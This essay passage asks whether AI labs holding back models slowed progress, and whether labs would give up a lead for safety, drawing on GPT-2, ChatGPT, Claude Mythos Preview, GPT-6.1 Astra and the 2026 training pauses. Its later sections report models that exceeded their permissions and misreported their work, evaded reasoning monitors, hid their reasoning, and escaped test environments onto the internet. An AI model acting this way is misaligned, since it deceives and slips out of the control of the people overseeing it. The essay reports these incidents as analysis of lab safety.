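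The most damaging objection to Christiano's view is that progress may speed up further progress. A successful product brings in money and recruits, which help build a better product, so an early delay could grow instead of shrinking. Christiano acknowledges that others believe this. He thinks the past decade of AI is evidence against it, but says the question is not straightforward and that he has not seen anyone set out the opposing case in detail.

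Other critics have said that there is no clear line between revealing what a model can already do and discovering something new. For example, researchers found that models answer hard questions better if they write out their reasoning first. Existing models could already do this, but labs then trained later models to do it. On this view, closing an overhang also lets later development start from a more advanced point. Christiano answered that people took up the technique when models became good enough to benefit from it, so earlier publicity would have changed little.

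Some critics also distrust the argument that someone else would soon have made the same advance. Any researcher can make that argument, and if they all do, their small accelerations add up. This is a fair warning about motives, but it does not show how much lost time is later recovered, which nobody has measured for any of the withheld models.

### How much ChatGPT sped things up

If withholding models slows AI development, releasing them should speed it up, and ChatGPT's release should have had the largest effect. Christiano and a reader named Oliver argued about the size of that effect in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

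Oliver thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI research by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano objected that public understanding had fallen so far behind the technology that something, probably GPT-4, was bound to draw attention to it. He allowed that people could reasonably call the launch "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", but he thought it unreasonable to credit a single product with investment that might have arrived a few months later anyway.

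They had been thinking of different totals. Oliver guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023, so $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano said he could probably accept that. Another reader thought Oliver's estimate was far too high and put the big technology companies' share at about $50 billion. If that was nearly all the investment, $10 billion would have been closer to 20%.

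They then guessed how much later artificial general intelligence would arrive if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Christiano said one to four weeks and Oliver said eight to 16. Oliver's figure was higher partly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards general intelligence than most AI spending does. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

GPT-4's launch date helps explain the gap between the two estimates. OpenAI released GPT-4 about 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so if GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by about 15 weeks. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks implies that slower progress later would have offset most of that gain, as his views on overhangs would predict. Oliver's figure requires either that at least half of the 15-week gain lasted or that GPT-4 would not have had the same effect.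 There is some reason to doubt that GPT-4 would have had that effect, since GPT-3.5 caused no boom while only developers could use it.

Both men called their numbers guesses, and neither based his on a detailed model of AI progress. Yet one of them thought the launch did serious harm and still put its effect at no more than about four months. If releasing ChatGPT, which reached 100 million people, changed the arrival of advanced AI by only weeks or months, then withholding GPT-2 probably didn't change it much, since far fewer people would have noticed that model.

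### Why a change in trend would not settle it

If investment, training computation and model performance grew faster after November 2022 than before, ChatGPT would not necessarily be the cause. Investors put large sums into AI soon after the launch, including Microsoft's $10 billion for OpenAI. But Musk's testimony suggests that this deal may have been under discussion already, and other investors might have come in because of Stable Diffusion or GPT-4.

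The expected effect, an extra 2% to 5%, would also be too small to see in figures for total AI investment. Oliver guessed that these can differ by about 50% from one year to another.

Estimates based on training computation have a similar problem. Cottier used data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, to estimate when the trend before 2020 would have produced a model trained with as much computation as GPT-3. He drew the trend in five ways, for instance by counting only language models or only the recent past. His estimates ranged from nine months to more than six years after GPT-3 actually appeared. With a range that wide, the method could not detect whether ChatGPT moved the field forward by a few weeks.

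Scores on capability tests can also mislead because models take months to train and test. The best publicly available model improved sharply when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in summer 2022, so ChatGPT's success cannot have caused the improvement. Any effect of the new money on models would have appeared later, after companies had bought chips and trained models on them. By then there would have been many other reasons for progress, including better chips and new training methods.

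Withholding models also distorts measurements of AI progress. A lab might improve its best model by ten points every year, but keep one year's model private and release the next. The public would see no progress for a year and then a 20-point jump, and may conclude that AI development has sped up, even though the lab's pace hasn't changed. DeepMind had Gopher for a year before publishing anything about it, so a chart that dates models by their announcement puts that advance in December 2021 instead of December 2020.

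## Whether these cases show that labs would give up a lead for safety

People also cite the delays of 2019 to 2022 to argue that, because labs held models back when they were ahead, a lab with a bigger lead would use some of it to be careful. A lab 12 months ahead of its nearest rival could stop for three months to work on safety and still be nine months ahead, while a lab with a one-month lead would end up two months behind. On this view, a large lead is good for safety as long as a careful lab holds it, and some people say the same about countries.

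The prediction that labs would give up a lead for safety rests on four assumptions. The first is that labs gave up something by withholding their models, since otherwise these cases don't show that they would give up a lead. The second is that they would do it again when competition is fiercer. The third is that they would delay training as well as release, and the fourth is that they would use the time to make their models safer. The labs' actions since 2022 provide some evidence on all four.

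### What the earlier delays cost

Optimists can point to Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022, which Amodei says probably lost the company the lead in consumer AI. In November 2026, he wrote more broadly that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice in ways outsiders can't easily see.

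The earlier cases don't show whether labs would give up a lead for safety. OpenAI had no product at stake when it withheld GPT-2, and outsiders still don't know whether Claude was ready to sell when Anthropic held it back. Both labs may have meant what they said, but a sceptic can still doubt that they gave up much.

A delay could cost far more now. Anthropic's stock market value was around $1.3 trillion by the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company that size can survive a delay that might have ruined a start-up, but its shareholders expect it to grow.

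The early cases are also a poor guide to how labs would act with a large lead, because no lab in them clearly had one. Even a lab that is well ahead may behave as if the race were close, because it can't see its rivals' private models.

The choice of cases is also biased, because people who make this argument start from models that labs held back and leave out the ones that labs released as soon as they could.

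### Anthropic's promises

In March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 and said the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the usual tests. Some people who followed Anthropic closely objected, because they had understood from its leaders that it would not advance the frontier, meaning it would not release a model better than everyone else's. Others replied that the company had never promised this.

The closest Anthropic came to a written commitment was a March 2023 post, which said that it did not want to speed up AI progress and tried to be careful about demonstrations. The post states an aim and leaves Anthropic to decide what counts as careful. The stronger version of the commitment seems to come from private conversations, which outsiders can't check.

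The release of Claude 3 in 2024 is at least consistent with Amodei's later explanation of the 2022 decision, since the race he had wanted to avoid was well under way by then. But this also means the 2022 decision was a poor basis for predicting what Anthropic would do once it had serious competitors.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this pledge. Under version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

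The new policy therefore relies on the same idea as the prediction about leads, that it makes sense for a lab to stop only when it is well ahead. There is a reasonable case for this, because if one of several equal labs stops, the others carry on and may be less careful. But Anthropic replaced a promise that applied however close its rivals were with a condition that it will seldom meet if leads stay as short as they have been.

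Amodei has another reason to think caution can survive competition. He says many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. This works even for a lab that is behind. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low, and that by racing to build powerful AI it also encourages others to race.

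### What changed between GPT-2 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back again in 2026, and then delayed training as well.

| Case | Evidence of danger | Competition | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Forecasts of misuse, with no large-scale misuse found | Others could copy it, but OpenAI had no product at stake | 9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Working attacks on real software | A lead of several months, by Amodei's account | About 4 months |
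| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not stay within its permissions well enough | A close contest with Anthropic for business customers | Never released; successor followed in nearly 2 months |
| OpenAI's autumn training pause | A model had got onto the internet | The same contest | 11 days |
| Anthropic's training delay | No incident of its own behind it, Amodei says | Roughly level with OpenAI | At least 6 weeks |

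Mythos Preview is the closest of these to GPT-2. In April 2026 Anthropic let only selected organisations use it, so that they could find and fix security flaws. The 11 named partners included Apple, Microsoft and Google, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, and more than 40 other organisations could use it to check important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

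Anthropic could describe what Mythos Preview had already done, while OpenAI had to guess what people might do with GPT-2. Mythos Preview had found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. In a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, compared with two in several hundred attempts by the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. These are Anthropic's own figures, but the software's maintainers can check whether a flaw is real. Nobody could check OpenAI's forecast about fake news that way.

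Unlike OpenAI in February 2019, Anthropic also said at the start how the restriction would end. It planned to test safeguards on a less dangerous Claude model and then release models like Mythos Preview widely. It made a model of that class generally available in June.

In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, quotes the remark. If he is right, this is the best example so far of a lab giving up a lead for safety. The main doubt about the 2022 Claude doesn't apply here, because outside organisations were using Mythos Preview by April and could see that it worked.

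Anthropic's loss is harder to estimate. Amodei estimated the lead himself, and he couldn't test his rivals' private models. Anthropic also planned to charge its partners once the free use ran out, at $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. The model's ability to find flaws in every major operating system was also good advertising for the company. Anthropic was giving up some sales for a few months while keeping others and preparing its next models.

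### GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic was worried about what people would do with Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was concerned about GPT-6.1 Astra's own behaviour. OpenAI held Astra back in late September, saying the model fell short of what it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards.

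OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold back GPT-6.1, and this difference from GPT-2 matters for the prediction. Spammers might have wanted GPT-2 because it did what they told it to, but a business doesn't want an assistant that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so holding back GPT-6.1 meant giving up an update. It reportedly kept the base model, the most expensive part of the work, for further training.

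OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Its system card makes it hard to tell how far the company had fixed the problem. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card as reporting that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

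The card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 could still be much better than the shelved GPT-6.1. But OpenAI had cited poor reporting to users as one reason for holding back GPT-6.1, and less than two months later it released GPT-6.2, which was in one respect worse at this than GPT-6, the version already on sale. Mowshowitz thought even similar scores were a bad sign, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve.

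Competition may have affected the timing. The release came two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and OpenAI advertised that GPT-6.2 had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. Anthropic had released new models on 9 November. These events show how little time a lab now has before it loses customers by delaying a release, though they don't show that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 too early.

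### Models that are dangerous before release

GPT-2 could not hurt anyone while it was unreleased, but the newest models can do harm before release. Anthropic reported that an earlier version of Mythos Preview escaped a secure test environment during internal use, reached the internet and posted details of how it had done so on public websites. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

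*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, described how the argument inside the labs had changed. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some employees doubted it was possible. They were debating whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only inside the company, and whether to train new ones at all.

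Mills did not name these people, and alarmed employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. But some of the overhang was already visible, since an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old.

If the labs kept their best models for internal use, they would repeat the pattern of 2019 to 2022 on a larger scale. They could use those models to help build the next ones, so although losing sales might look like a sacrifice, their lead over the public would keep growing. The danger of a model escaping would grow too. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

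The third assumption is therefore the most important. Withholding a model from customers does little to address concerns about losing control of a very capable model if the lab goes on to train a better one.

### Delays to training

None of the labs seems to have delayed training a model for safety reasons between 2019 and 2022, though OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so since.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using its most advanced models internally in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found several ways out, some through previously unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes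 frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI did hold back development during the pause, which it used to work on the problem that had caused it and which lasted about as long as the repairs took. Outsiders have only partly checked the result. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

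Anthropic's delay was longer, and no particular accident forced it. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January, by at least six weeks. He said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its security by then. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

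Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could check the new one, and that the company alone would decide when the model was ready. It also noted that new Claude models had gone on sale three weeks earlier, so customers had lost nothing they could see. But the same post reports that Anthropic had mentioned the delay on 26 October in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. That is a good reason to believe in the delay, and better evidence than Anthropic has offered for the one in 2022.

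UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that during the delay Anthropic was continuing smaller research projects, which Amodei said would make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

Neither lab had a comfortable lead when it slowed down. Mowshowitz reported that the best Anthropic and OpenAI models of November were almost level on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. This fits poorly with the view that labs slow down when they are far ahead. The two labs seem to have slowed because their models had become harder to control, and perhaps because each could see that the other was slowing too. This is encouraging because it suggests that a lab doesn't need a large lead before it will stop for a few weeks, but it doesn't support the idea that a larger lead would make it stop for longer.

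One of Anthropic's rules gives a rough idea of how much competition still limits it. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Amodei calls this an experiment. He wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days, which is four to six times as long. He may have other reasons for starting with a short period, but the difference is what we would expect if competition allows a lab acting alone only a little restraint.

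The same difficulty applies to a national lead. Suppose American labs are a year ahead of Chinese ones but within a month of one another. The United States could wait several months and still be ahead, but an American company that waited that long alone would fall behind the others. The national lead would give labs time for caution only if the companies agreed to slow down together or the government required it.

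### How the labs used the time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that labs had to "make wise use of the time we gain". They have made a fair start. UA.News reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had also fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws.

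Much of this work protects Anthropic's property as well as the public. One of its main projects is to train sensitive models on isolated computers so that thieves can't steal the weights. A stolen model could do great harm, so this is safety work too, but a lab might do it purely to protect its property.

The bigger doubt is whether a few weeks are enough. A lab can finish closing a hole in a test environment, but Mills's sources said that researchers had not found a technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, and that some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it. If nobody knows how to solve that problem, there is no way to tell whether six weeks or six months would be enough. A lab that sets a restart date may reach it with the problem unsolved, and it will then be under pressure to restart anyway.

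In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs agree on limits that none of them would cross until they had reached a particular safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor what a model is doing.

Pachocki proposed setting safety limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and which OpenAI had also used to describe GPT-2. Developers usually report it as a logarithm. On that scale, OpenAI's score has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects further large changes in capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI published its own scores to start the discussion, although he said this would give competitors a clearer picture of its position.

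Perplexity has faults that would matter in a binding agreement. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more pieces per word than OpenAI does. This lowers Anthropic's score, so a simple comparison would make it look closer to any limit than it was. Perplexity also measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI's score hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although its models improved enormously through later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that improvement. Mowshowitz still thought the measure useful and called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores.

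Pachocki said the limits should also draw on other measurements. But he did not name a first limit or a date, so OpenAI has not yet committed to stopping at any particular point.
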